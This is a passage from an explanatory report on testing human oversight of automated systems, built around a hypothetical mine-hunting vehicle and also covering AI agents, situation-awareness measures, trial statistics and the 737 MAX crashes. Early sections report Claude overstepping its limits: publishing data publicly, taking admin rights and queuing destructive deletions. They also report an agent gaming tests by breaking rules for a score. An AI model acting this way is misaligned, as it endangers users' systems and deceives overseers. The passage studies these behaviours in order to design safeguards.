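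However, a sensible plan can lead to a harmful command. An agent whose plan says "Remove unused files" may misjudge which files are in use and delete ones that are needed. The agent may also abandon the plan when a step fails. As with the mine hunter's mission, approval should cover one version of the plan, and a material change should require new approval. Software can enforce part of this by checking which files and services the agent touches, but it can't easily detect a change in the agent's goal.

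Limits set in advance deserve priority for an agent that can reach live systems, because they still hold when the user, the agent and the information on screen are all wrong. A plan to review and a few prompts before irreversible actions then direct the person's attention to where it is most likely to help. The team also needs a record of what the agent did, but only 20% of the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed logged or audited their agents' actions.

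### When the agent has the wrong scope

Many serious errors start when an agent with too much access receives an ordinary request. Anthropic describes three internal cases in which Claude exceeded its task on real systems. After failing to upload a report to an internal drive, Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. When someone requested read-only access to billing, it chose a role with full administrative control. In a long session, it tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 groups of running programs and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of processors.

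Auto mode blocked all three, and Claude then either found a safer method or checked with the user. Anthropic selected these successes, so they don't show how often the screen fails, but they illustrate why reviewing the result comes too late for this kind of error. A developer who later read the finished report would have found nothing wrong with it, even if it was publicly accessible.

Evaluations of AI agents need the same care with scope, because testers often give an agent difficult goals and let it act without approval. METR's standard evaluation involves about 1,000 runs, far too many for a person to approve each command. An agent may also break the testers' rules to get a high score, as GPT-5.6 Sol did. If the test is properly isolated, the main damage from such cheating is a misleading score.

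Suppose instead that testers tell an agent to break into an imaginary company on a closed network, but somebody has left an internet connection open. If the agent finds a real company with a similar name, it may attack that company while following its instructions. Like the minesweeper that searches the wrong rectangle, the agent could report success, and nothing in its own records would show the mistake.

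Telling the agent that the network is closed makes this worse, because it gives the agent a reason to treat every system it finds as part of the exercise. The testers should configure the network to block every address outside an approved list. Before each series of runs, someone who did not build the environment should try to reach an outside address from within it and confirm that the attempt fails. During the runs, a separate monitor should watch for outgoing connections and be able to halt every agent at once, because reviewing the records afterwards cannot prevent damage.

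Testers can check these precautions by deliberately introducing a set-up error, as with the mission plans. For example, they could leave a harmless server of their own reachable from the supposedly closed network and see whether the inspection finds it before the runs begin. If it doesn't, they can measure how long the monitor takes to stop the runs.

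## Measuring whether operators understand the system

Seeding errors into mission plans shows how many a crew catches, but not why the crew misses the rest. Suppose an operator sends the mine hunter over soft mud, where its sonar works badly. The operator may not know about the sonar's weakness, may not have seen the mud on the display, or may have noticed the mud and assumed that the software would handle it. More training could help an operator who doesn't know about the weakness, but would do little for one whose display doesn't show the mud.

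The CDAO's HSI framework offers evaluators thirteen concepts for investigating questions like this. A programme shouldn't measure all thirteen in one test, because the crew would spend more time answering questions than running the mission. The Department of Defense's guidebook on AI-enabled systems summarises its recommended actions for these concepts in a programme's test strategy. The concepts fall into three groups, which roughly follow the order of an operator's work. The table applies these groups to the mine hunter.

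| Group | Question about the operator | Examples of what testers can measure |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding the situation | Do they know what the vehicle is doing and what it will do next? | Mental model, situation awareness |
| Deciding when to use the system | Do they know which missions suit it and when to doubt its results? | Boundary awareness, reliance, trust |
| Making it act | Can they give the right command in time? | Response time, wrong commands, workload |

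An evaluator can choose which concepts to measure by working out what a person has to know at each touchpoint on the ranked list. When there are few touchpoints, four concepts usually deserve the most effort. Before launch, the operator needs a mental model of the vehicle and boundary awareness. At each later contact, they need situation awareness. When they accept or reject the vehicle's results, they need calibrated reliance, which means relying on the system only where it performs well.

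Testers have no agreed standard for measuring whether operators understand a system. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's *Proposed Standard* describes a working group's outline for a standard on testing human-AI systems, which would serve as industry guidance.

### Predicting what the vehicle will do

Testers can't observe an operator's mental model directly, so they describe a scenario and ask the operator to predict what the vehicle will do. They then compare the prediction with what the vehicle does in that scenario, either in simulation or at sea. The scenarios have to be new to the operator, who might otherwise remember what happened in training without understanding why.

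Suppose an operator makes predictions for 40 scenarios. The vehicle succeeds in the 30 where conditions are within its limits and fails in the 10 where they are not.

| What the vehicle does | Operator expects success | Operator expects failure |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds (30 scenarios) | 29 | 1 |
| Fails (10 scenarios) | 7 | 3 |

The operator correctly predicts the outcome of 32 out of 40 missions, or 80%, while someone who expected success every time would score 75%. The operator foresees only 3 of the 10 failures, and would launch the other 7 missions that fail expecting them to go well.

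As with the seeded errors, the overall figure depends on the mix of successes and failures. If only 2% of real missions fall outside the vehicle's limits, the same operator would be right about 95% of the time. Someone who always expected success would be right 98% of the time but would never foresee a failure. Testers should therefore report separately that the operator foresaw 97% of the successes and 30% of the failures. With only ten failures, the second figure is very rough, with a 95% confidence interval from about 7% to 65%.

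Signal detection theory can help explain a result like this because it separates how well people tell two situations apart from how readily they give one answer. The operator predicted failure in 30% of the scenarios where the vehicle failed and in 3.3% of those where it succeeded. On a standard bell curve, these rates correspond to z-scores of −0.52 and −1.83. The difference, d′, is 1.31, whereas guessing would give zero. An operator who could tell the scenarios apart equally well but had no bias towards expecting success would foresee about 74% of the failures and wrongly predict failure in about 26% of the successes.

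This operator therefore seems to have some idea of what makes the vehicle fail but seems too optimistic. Practice on missions that fail might help this operator more than another lecture on how the sonar works, whereas an operator with a d′ near zero would need the lecture. The calculation assumes that the operator's impressions of the two kinds of scenario follow bell curves with the same spread, and ten failures are too few to check that.

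Asking operators for the probability that a mission will succeed gives testers more information than asking for a yes or no. If the mission later fails, an operator who gave it a 55% chance of success had doubts, while one who gave it 99% had almost none. The Brier score, which squares the gap between the forecast and the outcome, gives the first operator a penalty of 0.30 and the second a penalty of 0.98.

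Operators who expect a failure should also say what form it will take and why. An operator who expects the vehicle to return to the ship, when it will settle on the seabed, has foreseen the failure but would look in the wrong place. An operator can also make a correct prediction for the wrong reason. For example, one who blames the depth of the water for a problem that the mud caused will make a wrong prediction at the next shallow, muddy site.

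### Knowing where the limits are

The prediction test covers conditions in which testers know what the vehicle does. Boundary awareness also includes knowing which conditions nobody has tested. Testers can measure this by asking operators to sort scenarios into "works", "fails" and "untested", then comparing their answers with the test records.

Suppose testers have found that the mine hunter's sonar works over sand in currents of up to 2 knots and fails over soft mud, but nobody has tried it over seagrass. An operator who answers "works" for seagrass is wrong even if the vehicle would find every mine there, because they would launch without knowing they were taking a risk. This mistake could also do far more harm than calling a sandy site untested, which might only delay the mission, so a single score for all errors would be misleading.

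A written knowledge test is the cheapest measure. Testers can ask for the water-current limit and mark the answer objectively, but an operator may be able to recall "2 knots" without recognising a 3-knot current. It's therefore worth presenting similar cases in two forms, ten in which the testers state the speed of the current and ten in which the operator has to work it out from the vehicle's track and the usual displays. A score of nine on the first set and four on the second would suggest that the operator knows the limit but can't tell when the vehicle is about to cross it. In that case, the programme should look at the display before ordering more training. If the operator scored four on both, they probably never learned the limit.

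Some conditions exceed the vehicle's limits only in combination. It might cope with a 2-knot current or a steep slope but lose its position when it meets both. Testing operators on each limit separately won't show whether they know this, and neither will a multiple-choice test in which the dangerous combination is already written out.

The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a review of research needs, also covers testing AI systems beyond their boundary conditions. Such tests are useful for operators as well as engineers, because if every demonstration takes place in conditions the vehicle can handle, operators have little reason to expect it to fail.

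### Freezing a mission to ask questions

Situation awareness concerns the mission in progress, so it has to be measured during a mission rather than before launch. The best-known direct measure is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which Mica Endsley introduced in 1988. Testers freeze a simulated mission at an unpredictable moment and blank the screens. The operator then answers questions about the situation, and the testers compare the answers with the simulator's record.

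For the mine hunter, testers could measure perception by asking the operator how much battery remains, and understanding by asking whether the vehicle's drift has left a gap in its coverage. They could measure prediction by asking whether the vehicle will reach its next surfacing point before it has to use reserve power.

Testers should score these levels separately, because an operator who can read out the vehicle's position but not explain what it means could still earn a reasonable combined score. *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* (Green, Armstrong and Mantua, 2023) describes an experiment in which people understood the situation less well under full automation than under partial automation or none.

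Writing good questions takes a lot of work. Green and colleagues recommend a goal-directed task analysis, in which testers interview experts about the operator's goals, the decisions each goal requires, and the information each decision needs. Testers then base the questions on that information. The questions can't simply be copied from another system, because operators need to know only what matters for their task.

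Having few touchpoints in a mission also makes freezes harder to time. If the crew can reach the mine hunter for only ten minutes in every two hours, freezes spread evenly over the mission will mostly fall when the operator can't do anything. It would be better to put most of them at random moments within the ten-minute contacts, with a few elsewhere so that operators can't tell when to prepare.

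*A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness* (Endsley, 2021) compares SAGAT with its main alternative, the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM). In SPAM, the mission keeps running and the displays stay visible. A signal indicates that a question is waiting, and the operator accepts the question when they have time. Testers measure how long the operator then takes to answer correctly. The delay before the operator accepts the question gives some indication of workload.

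*Measuring Situation Awareness*, a 2026 synthesis of 14 systematic reviews, reports that SAGAT detected the difference researchers expected in 85.5% of 152 studies, and in 94% of the 64 that used it as intended. The figure for SPAM was 64%. SPAM also hurt performance or raised workload in 6 of the 15 studies that checked, while none of 11 studies found such an effect for SAGAT. However, other reviews in the synthesis warned that SAGAT's freezes can alter the awareness it is supposed to measure.

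Endsley invented SAGAT, so these figures need some caution. A count of studies that found the expected difference will also be too high if researchers left disappointing results unpublished. According to Green and colleagues, the two methods seem to predict performance about equally well. They call both reliable, but the 2026 synthesis found inconsistent evidence for SAGAT's reliability and none for that of live questions. In one study of nursing students, the internal consistency of SAGAT scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.72, while researchers usually want at least 0.70.

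Live questions can also draw the operator's attention to faults that testers have seeded. If the operator is asked "Is any boat near the surfacing point?" and then halts the ascent, the testers can't tell whether the operator would have noticed the boat without the question. SPAM questions and seeded faults therefore belong in separate runs, or at least in separate parts of a run.

Freezing is rarely possible outside a simulator. *Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars* points out that the interruptions would make SAGAT hard to use in real traffic. Green and colleagues suggest adding a simulated exercise of less than a day to an operational test, so that the main test stays realistic. Eye tracking doesn't interrupt operators, but it shows only where they look, not what they understand. In *Physiological measurement of situation awareness*, Festa, Kim and colleagues (2025)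 studied two ways of recording brain activity as alternatives to freezes, including while people monitored automation. The study was small, with 29 participants for one method and 24 for the other.

Testers often measure one person at a time, although the mine hunter has both an operator and an officer. Harris, Mansikka and Virtanen make a similar point about pilots, who also work in teams. If the operator knows that the vehicle drifted and the officer knows which strip matters most, both may score well individually while neither realises that the important strip has a gap. Testers can ask both the same questions during a freeze and check whether the person who makes each decision has the information needed to make it.

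### Does better awareness lead to better performance?

A high score for situation awareness doesn't guarantee a good intervention. Bakdash (2021) pooled 678 effects from 77 papers and found an average correlation of 0.26 between situation awareness and performance, which means awareness accounts for roughly 7% of the variation in performance. Individual effects could plausibly range from −0.15 to 0.60. Bakdash concludes that improving awareness may not improve performance much and that the major theories may need revision. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), an analysis of 265 effects from 87 studies, describes the relationship as moderate and positive.

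The two analyses differ less than they appear to, since neither suggests that awareness determines the outcome. An operator may understand that the vehicle is about to hit a boat but lack the time to stop it, or may know very little and still press the right button. Poor measures also weaken the correlation, and Bakdash's average covers ten different measures. Higher SAGAT scores are therefore not enough to show that a new display is useful, and testers still need to count correct interventions.

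The reverse inference is also unsafe. Good performance doesn't show that an operator understood the situation, because most missions go well without any intervention.

### Why self-reports mislead

Questionnaires are cheap, quick and easy to give after a mission, which helps to explain why Green and colleagues find that they make up most of the awareness measurement in operational tests. But operators can't report what they don't know they have missed. An operator who unknowingly launched a search in the wrong area of water would have good reason to rate their own awareness highly if the search itself ran well.

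The Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART) shows how a rating can measure something else. In its simplest form, operators rate their understanding, the demands on their attention, and the attention they have available. The score is

understanding − (demand − supply).

Suppose each rating runs from 1 to 7. An operator who understands a quiet mission poorly might give 3 for understanding, 1 for demand and 6 for supply, for a score of 8. An operator who understands a busy mission well might give 6, 6 and 4, for a score of 4. The first operator scores twice as high despite understanding less, mostly because of the lower workload.

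SART predicts performance only weakly, according to Green and colleagues. In one study described in the 2026 synthesis, people who rated their awareness higher on SART were more confident in their answers but less accurate. Most of the comparisons in the synthesis showed no significant correlation between SART and direct questions.

People overestimate how well they understand machines. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, then to write out how each one worked. People's ratings of their own understanding fell after they wrote the explanations. An interviewer can likewise ask an operator "What will the vehicle do if it loses its position?" instead of "Do you understand the vehicle?"

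Ratings by an expert observer avoid some of these problems, but the observer sees only behaviour. An operator who sits calmly through an ascent may know that the area is clear or may have forgotten about it. Evidence for many instruments is also thin. *Measuring situation awareness in health care providers*, a review of 15 instruments, called them all promising but recommended none as the most suitable, because there was too little good evidence that their content covers what it should.

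The most common workload questionnaire is NASA's Task Load Index, in which people rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance. These ratings are useful because workload partly depends on how hard the work feels. But one rating for a whole mission can hide a short peak. If the load is 15 out of 100 during 110 minutes of waiting and 85 during a ten-minute contact, the average over time is only 21. Testers should ask about each touchpoint separately, soon after it happens.

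Testers can check the ratings by giving the operator a small secondary task, such as responding to a light. Slower responses suggest that the main task leaves less attention to spare. The secondary task can interfere with a short, urgent touchpoint, so it is better suited to simulated runs.

Workload measures can't stand in for measures of situation awareness. In *Divergence in situation awareness and workload* (Endsley, Dixon and colleagues, 2024), participants operated uncrewed vehicles in a simulated space-station inspection. Overall, their situation awareness fell by about 20% as workload rose. The study measured workload with ratings and a secondary task. For half of the participants, awareness was correlated with only one of these measures, and for another 30%, it was correlated with neither. A manager who reduced an individual operator's workload and assumed that their awareness had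 improved would often be wrong.

### Comparing reliance with performance

To measure reliance, testers record what operators do when the system is right and when it is wrong. Suppose the mine hunter labels each of 100 contacts "mine" or "rock" and gets 90 right. Three operators each decide whether to accept each label or switch it to the other one.

| Operator | Correct labels accepted | Wrong labels accepted | Share of all labels accepted | Final labels correct |
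|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts 90% at random | 81 of 90 | 9 of 10 | 90% | 82 |
| Looks for signs of error | 86 of 90 | 4 of 10 | 90% | 92 |
| Accepts everything | 90 of 90 | 10 of 10 | 100% | 90 |

If a vehicle's labels are right 90% of the time, an operator who accepts 90% of them at random matches that rate but does worse than one who accepts them all. Calibrated reliance therefore has to mean telling correct labels from wrong ones. Testers should report how many wrong labels the operator accepts and how many correct ones they reject, and should count mines labelled as rocks separately because those errors do the most harm.

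An operator who accepts the vehicle's label "rock" may have trusted the vehicle or recognised a rock, so agreement alone doesn't prove reliance. Testers can separate the two by recording the operator's own answer before showing the label. But answering first may make operators think harder. If the fielded console shows the label immediately, this method could make them look more careful than they are at work, so some runs should also show the label immediately.

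When a vehicle has few touchpoints, the operator's most important decisions about relying on it are whether to launch it and whether to accept its search result. Operators in the test need a realistic alternative, such as sending a crewed ship, with the delay that would cause. Without one, they will use the vehicle whatever they think of it, and the testers will learn nothing about their judgment.

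Trust scales measure an attitude. A widely used one, which Jiun-Yin Jian, Ann Bisantz and Colin Drury published in 2000, has people rate 12 statements about an automated system from 1 to 7. A score of 5.8 can't show whether trust is calibrated, because no particular score is correct for a vehicle that is right 90% of the time. The scale is more useful for comparisons. If operators trust the vehicle as much over mud as over sand, although it performs far worse over mud, their understanding of it is flawed. Their behaviour may still be sound, since an operator who trusts a vehicle may check its work anyway because the procedure requires it.

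### Do explanations and confidence displays help?

Designers often try to improve reliance by having a system explain its answer or show its confidence level. Several experiments in 2025 tested this with language models. The participants answered questions or solved problems rather than running missions, but the results are discouraging enough that a programme should test such displays before relying on them.

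Sunnie Kim and colleagues ran a preregistered experiment with 308 people who used a language model's answers to factual questions. Explanations made people rely more on the answers, whether they were right or wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when the model provided sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. Mark Steyvers and colleagues found that people overestimated the accuracy of answers that came with a model's usual explanations. Longer explanations raised people's confidence, although the answers were no more accurate. Rewording the explanations to reflect the model's internal confidence helped people judge whether the answers were correct.

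Jessica Bo and colleagues tested three interventions with 400 people: a disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain parts, and advice that left out the direct answer. These reduced overreliance but generally did not improve appropriate reliance. This can happen when a warning makes people doubt all advice, because rejecting good advice offsets the benefit of rejecting bad advice.

Confidence displays can also do lasting harm. Jingshu Li and colleagues found that people's confidence in their own decisions moved towards the confidence an AI displayed, and the shift could persist after the AI was no longer involved. Immediate feedback on whether decisions were right reduced the effect. If an officer's doubts fade because the vehicle displays high confidence, the officer is no longer an independent check on the vehicle.

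Some explanations help people learn. In an experiment with 628 people, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested explanations that contrasted the AI's choice with the one a person would probably have made. People who saw these explanations later made better decisions without the AI than people who saw ordinary ones, and they were no less accurate while using it. Such explanations may suit training better than a ten-minute radio contact, when operators have little time to read.

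Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argue that explanations improve decisions mainly when they let a person verify the answer. This would explain why sources helped in Kim's experiment, since people can check them. The mine hunter's operator can check little if the system only says "Classified as rock because of its shape." They would be better able to judge the classification, and disagree with it, if the system showed the sonar image with the supposed edges marked, next to a view from another angle.

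Testers should check the vehicle's confidence figure against its actual accuracy before they test the operator. Suppose that inside its limits, the vehicle shows 92% confidence on average and is right 90% of the time, while outside them it shows 88% and is right 55% of the time. The display then overstates the vehicle's accuracy by 33 percentage points outside the limits, where the operator most needs a reliable figure. An operator who has learned to believe the display will be worse off there than one who has no figure. Overall averages can hide this problem. If 5% of contacts fall outside the limits, the averages are about 92% confidence and 88% accuracy, which looks acceptable.

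### Linking behaviour, survey and interview

Each measure can mislead, so testers combine them, which researchers call triangulation. This works only if the measures come from the same person on the same mission and the testers link them to that mission's outcome. A programme fails to meet these conditions if it surveys one crew, interviews another and reports the average trust score beside the average success rate.

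In the invented example below, each of four operators receives a plan that crosses a patch of soft mud. The correct response is to mark the patch for another kind of search. In the survey, each operator rates how well they understood the vehicle's limits on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Operator | Behaviour and outcome | Survey | Interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Launches unchanged, patch not properly searched | 6 | Thought the sonar worked over mud |
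| B | Launches unchanged, patch not properly searched | 3 | Suspected a problem, but thought only the officer could change the plan |
| C | Marks the patch, which gets another search | 6 | Thought the water there was too shallow |
| D | Marks the patch, which gets another search | 4 | Knew that the sonar fails over mud |

The operators who marked the patch rated themselves 5 on average, and those who didn't rated themselves 4.5, so an evaluator would learn almost nothing from the survey alone. Grouping the operators by behaviour alone would put C with D, although C was right by luck and would probably launch over mud in deeper water. It would also put A with B, although A needs to learn about the sonar and B needs the authority to change the plan, or a quick way to ask the officer. Only D both understood the problem and acted on it, despite a modest self-rating.

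The operator should complete the survey straight after the mission and before anyone tells them how it went, because people who learn that they succeeded tend to rate their awareness higher. The interview comes next, still before the operator learns the outcome, with a recording of the mission to help their memory. "What did you expect to happen here?" is a better question than "Did you notice the mud?", which reveals that there was mud. The interviewer shouldn't be the operator's commander or the vehicle's developer, since people may hesitate to admit confusion to a commander or criticise a product to its developer.

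People don't always know why they acted, and some will come up with a sensible reason afterwards. If the interview conflicts with the recording, testers can give the operator another scenario in which each explanation would lead to a different action. For C, that scenario would be a muddy patch in deep water. The U.S. Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory (2022) also recommends scenario-based methods for evaluating technology that affects pilots' decisions and situation awareness.

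A programme with many operators may not have time to interview them all, but it should interview some who succeeded. If testers speak only to operators who failed, they will miss those who, like C, made the right choice for the wrong reason.

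## Designing tests for rare interventions

Testers can measure how an operator intervenes only when one is needed. Suppose the mine hunter's operator has to halt an ascent on one mission in 200. Observing 59 such interventions would take about 11,800 missions, or 32 years at one mission a day. Testers therefore have to create the rare events, without teaching crews to expect them.

### From drawings to sea trials

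Crews who have seen a failure once can't be surprised by it again, so testers should fix as many faults as they can before running surprise tests.

| Stage | Who or what takes part | What testers learn | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk-through of drawings and mock-ups | A few future operators | Which information, controls or authority are missing | Whether people act in time |
| Simulation without people | Vehicle software, in thousands of runs | Where the vehicle fails and whether its fallbacks work | How people respond |
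| Simulator runs with seeded failures | Trained crews | How people respond to a failure they did not expect | Effects of fatigue, weather and real danger |
| Operational trial | Representative crews with the final vehicle | Whether the whole mission works | Effects of failures too rare or dangerous to stage |

*DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024), which sets the Department of Defense's rules for operational testing, calls for realistic conditions early in a programme, while a redesign is still affordable. Even with a cardboard mock-up of the console, an operator can notice that the ascent alarm doesn't show the distance to the nearest boat.

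The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, made 13 recommendations on the department's test policies. Some called for test plans to include agreements on how users will give feedback throughout development. The department accepted seven, partly accepted five and, according to GAO slides, rejected only the one asking the Navy to adopt these agreements. The manager of a naval mine hunter may therefore have to arrange regular sessions with operators without a policy that requires them.

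Before the simulations start, analysts can search the design for unsafe commands. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) examines how harm could follow if somebody fails to give a command, gives it when it is dangerous, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or applies it for too long or too briefly. For example, the mine hunter could hit a boat if nobody tells it to halt, or hover just below the surface in the path of the next boat if the halt lasts too long.

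The Department of Defense describes a team that applied STPA to an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network. Although the aircraft had already been through its mandatory safety reviews, the team found 50 more safety-critical issues before they could endanger a flight, and made 49 changes to the flight test procedures. The issues included ambiguous handoffs between human and machine and a potentially unsafe manoeuvre for handing control back to a person. This is one case, and the department warns that the quality of the results depends heavily on the analysts.

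Simulation then narrows down which conditions to test with crews. If five conditions (current, depth, seabed, boat traffic and link quality) can each take four values, there are 1,024 combinations, far too many to try with people. Sixteen well-chosen runs can include every possible pair of values, although they may miss a failure that needs three conditions at once. A computer can try all 1,024 without a crew. The department recommends software that searches for conditions in which a small change makes the vehicle behave very differently. Testers can run crews through those conditions in the simulator and check a few of them at sea, since the simulator may be wrong about where the behavior changes.

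Testers deliberately cause failures such as a crashed program, a slow link or an invalid command. They check whether the vehicle recovers or stops safely, and whether the operator gets a clear message. Programmers can automate many of these checks and repeat them after every software update. Testers need crews for failures whose outcome depends on a human response.

The operational trial comes last. The department's instruction requires trained operators, a system representative of the one it will field, and realistic conditions, including relevant extremes. Seeding a failure at sea also requires a safety crew with a separate way to stop the vehicle, in case the operators miss the failure. If the mine hunter has passed its tests only over sand and in weak currents, the Navy could approve it for missions in those conditions first. The department calls this task-based certification and compares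 it to the way human operators qualify for one task after another.

### Missing answers and changes of control

Some runs should leave out the human response, as the department's September 2025 guidebook advises. The simplest method is to disconnect the operator's controls and let the mission continue.

A late answer can cause more trouble than no answer. Suppose the mine hunter waits ten minutes for a label, records the contact as a possible mine and starts to dive. If the operator's answer arrives three seconds later, the vehicle might stop diving, change the record or apply the label to the next contact. Testers should therefore send answers just before the deadline, just after it and during the fallback.

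Runs without a response are also easy to repeat, because they don't require participants who can still be surprised. A computer could repeat the mine hunter's fallback 299 times in varied conditions before any crew arrives. The programme should therefore know at least as much about its fallback as about its operators.

Other test runs need to move the operator between being in, on and out of the loop. There are six possible changeovers, and each can fail in its own way.

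| Changeover | Example from the mine hunter | Failure to provoke |
|---|---|---|
| Out to in | It surfaces and asks for a label | The operator is busy with the sonar settings |
| In to out | It receives the label and dives | It dives before the whole answer arrives |
| Out to on | It comes within range of the acoustic link | The display shows an old position as current |
| On to out | It leaves the link's range | The operator believes they can still halt it |
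| On to in | It stops and asks to leave the channel | The operator keeps watching the track and misses the request |
| In to on | The operator approves a detour and goes back to monitoring | It waits for another approval that nobody expects to give |

The department recommends a different emphasis for each position. When the human is in the loop, testers should focus on whether the interface presents the system's recommendation well enough for an informed decision. When the human is on the loop, they should test whether the system detects anomalies and alerts the person, and whether that person responds effectively. When the human is out of the loop, they should check that the system acts reliably within its commander's intent. Testing each position separately isn't enough, as the "on to out" row shows. The operator may monitor well while the link works, and the vehicle may behave well without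 it, but the operator could still waste a minute trying to halt a vehicle that can't receive the command.

### How many trials a claim needs

If the true success rate is r and the trials are independent, the chance of n successes in a row is r^n. To claim a success rate with 95% confidence, testers need enough trials that a system below that rate would have less than a 5% chance of passing them all. A system with a 90% success rate has a 4.7% chance of passing 29 trials in a row (0.9^29), so 29 trials without a failure support a success rate of at least 90%.

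| Success rate to support at 95% confidence | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |

If n trials produce no failures, the results are still consistent with a failure rate of up to roughly 3/n. Ten demonstrations without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of about 26% (the approximation gives 30%, slightly too high, because the number of trials is so small).

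A test that allows no failures can also fail good crews. Crews that succeed 99% of the time have a 45% chance of failing at least once in 59 trials, even though the test is meant to show a success rate of only 95%. A programme that can run 93 trials and allow one failure gives those crews a better chance of passing without weakening the claim. The programme has to choose this rule before the test, because a tester who adds trials only after seeing a failure can end up accepting a worse system.

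Repeating a failed test causes a similar problem. Suppose the true success rate is only 90%, and the programme makes a small, ineffective change after each failed test. The system has a 4.7% chance of passing a 29-trial test on one attempt, but a 21% chance of passing at least once in five attempts. The test report should therefore list every attempt, including those before the latest fix.

The department's instruction encourages testers to combine evidence from different stages with Bayesian methods, which update an earlier estimate as new results arrive. If testers begin by treating every success rate as equally likely, they need 58 successes without a failure to reach a 95% probability that the rate is above 95%. If they already have 40 successes in a simulator and count each as half a live trial, they need only 38 live successes.

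This saves 20 trials, but the "half" is a judgment about how closely the simulator matches conditions at sea. Under the instruction, testers should set criteria for using earlier data and check whether later hardware or software changes have invalidated those data. If an update shortens the time before the vehicle surfaces, earlier successes at halting it should count for little or nothing.

### First responses need new people

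The arithmetic assumes independent trials, but a given failure can surprise a person only once. Someone who has halted one unsafe ascent will watch for the next. In the takeover studies pooled by Zhang and colleagues, people were on average one second faster at their second takeover than at their first.

In 2013, the psychologist Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 18 experienced airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator, using emergencies that pilots routinely practise. The pilots responded well when the emergencies were presented as they are in training. When the same emergencies came unexpectedly, their responses were slower and varied more. A test in which operators know what emergency to expect can show whether they know the procedure, which is useful, but it provides little evidence of whether they will recognise when to use it.

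To support a 95% success rate for first responses, a programme needs to test 59 different people, or 59 crews if the crew responds as a team. Ten operators who each do six trials produce 60 results but much less information. If the correlation between one person's results is 0.3, a standard correction divides the number of trials by 1 + (6 − 1) × 0.3, or 2.5. The 60 trials are then equivalent to about 24 independent ones, and a perfect record supports a success rate of 88% instead of 95%. The correction also doesn't account for operators no longer being surprised in later trials.

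A small navy may not have 59 crews, but it could test those it has, report the wider uncertainty and redesign the touchpoint so that less depends on the operator's first response. For example, slowing the mine hunter's ascent would help every operator, including those who haven't been tested. Testers can also get more data from each crew by surprising it with several unrelated failures over several weeks, although crews will gradually come to expect something to go wrong.

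Medical-device testing uses far fewer people. In its 2016 guidance on human factors, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends at least 15 participants from each distinct user group in a validation test. For the mine hunter, this would mean 15 operators and 15 officers. The FDA cites a 2003 study by Laura Faulkner, who had 60 people use time-sheet software and then drew random groups from them. Groups of 15 found 97% of the known problems on average, and no group found fewer than 90%.

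The FDA wants manufacturers to test with users so they can find serious errors in use, work out the causes and decide whether the design should change. A test with 15 people will usually reveal common problems but can miss rare ones. A problem that affects one user in five has a 96% chance of appearing at least once, while one that affects one user in a hundred has a 14% chance. If all 15 people succeed, the result shows only that the success rate is at least 82%, at 95% confidence.

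The two approaches work well in sequence. A programme can first test with about 15 people per group to find and fix design faults, then recruit new people to estimate how often the improved design works. Reporting "15 out of 15" as proof of reliability would misuse the medical standard.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, show what can happen when testers reproduce a failure without the confusion that comes with it. The crashes killed 346 people. In both cases, a faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high, and software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) responded by repeatedly pushing it down.

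Boeing assumed in its safety assessment that pilots would recognise and counter an unwanted MCAS activation. The company tested this in a simulator by making the stabiliser move as MCAS would move it. In its September 2019 recommendations, the NTSB pointed out that Boeing had not simulated the sensor failure that could cause the movement. The test pilots therefore did not face the failure's other effects. In the accidents, these effects included a control column that shook to warn of a stall that was not happening, and warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed.

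Boeing's assumption that pilots would correct an unwanted MCAS activation affected the design as well as the training. It led Boeing to give such an activation a lower hazard rating, which required less rigorous analysis and allowed MCAS to act on a single sensor. Boeing relied on the pilots' response as a safeguard, but nobody had tested that response in the conditions in which it would be needed.

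The day before the Indonesian crash, another crew had met the same fault on the same aircraft and landed safely with the help of an extra pilot in the cockpit. In the NRC's terms for manual actions, the response was feasible but not reliable. A US House committee reported in 2020 that, as early as 2012, one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation in a simulator and had judged the result catastrophic.

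The NTSB recommended that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) make Boeing reassess the aircraft, taking into account all the alerts pilots could face, and apply the same principle to other airliners. It also asked the FAA to work with human factors experts to develop better methods for checking assumptions about how pilots respond, and then to add those methods to its rules.

Before the Boeing 737 MAX could carry passengers in the United States again, the FAA required software that compares readings from two sensors, activates MCAS only once for each event and lets pilots counteract it with the control column. The FAA also required pilots to train in a simulator. European regulators let crews disable a false stall warning so that it would not distract them.

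In December 2020, Congress changed the certification law to require manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including details of systems that can alter the flight path without a pilot's input. After two years, new airliners would also need an alerting system that helps pilots prioritise warnings. Congress later exempted two unfinished versions of the 737 MAX from the alerting requirement, on condition that Boeing add a further check on the sensors and a way to silence false stall warnings.

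These changes make a repeat of the MCAS accidents much less likely. For other systems, the NTSB's recommendation on testing assumptions matters more, because the next unexpected combination of alerts will come from a different fault. Testers should introduce the cause of a failure and let its effects spread. For the mine hunter, they would feed the software a false depth reading instead of only sounding the ascent alarm. The operator might then see a wrong position, a battery warning and a lost-link message at the same time, and take far longer than eight seconds to decide what to do.

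### Separating the crew from the machine

An overall success rate can hide what the crew contributes. In the invented results below, crews supervise a system through 200 runs, each requiring one decision.

| System's decision | Runs | What the crews do | Successful runs | Failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 180 | Wrongly override 4 | 176 | 4 |
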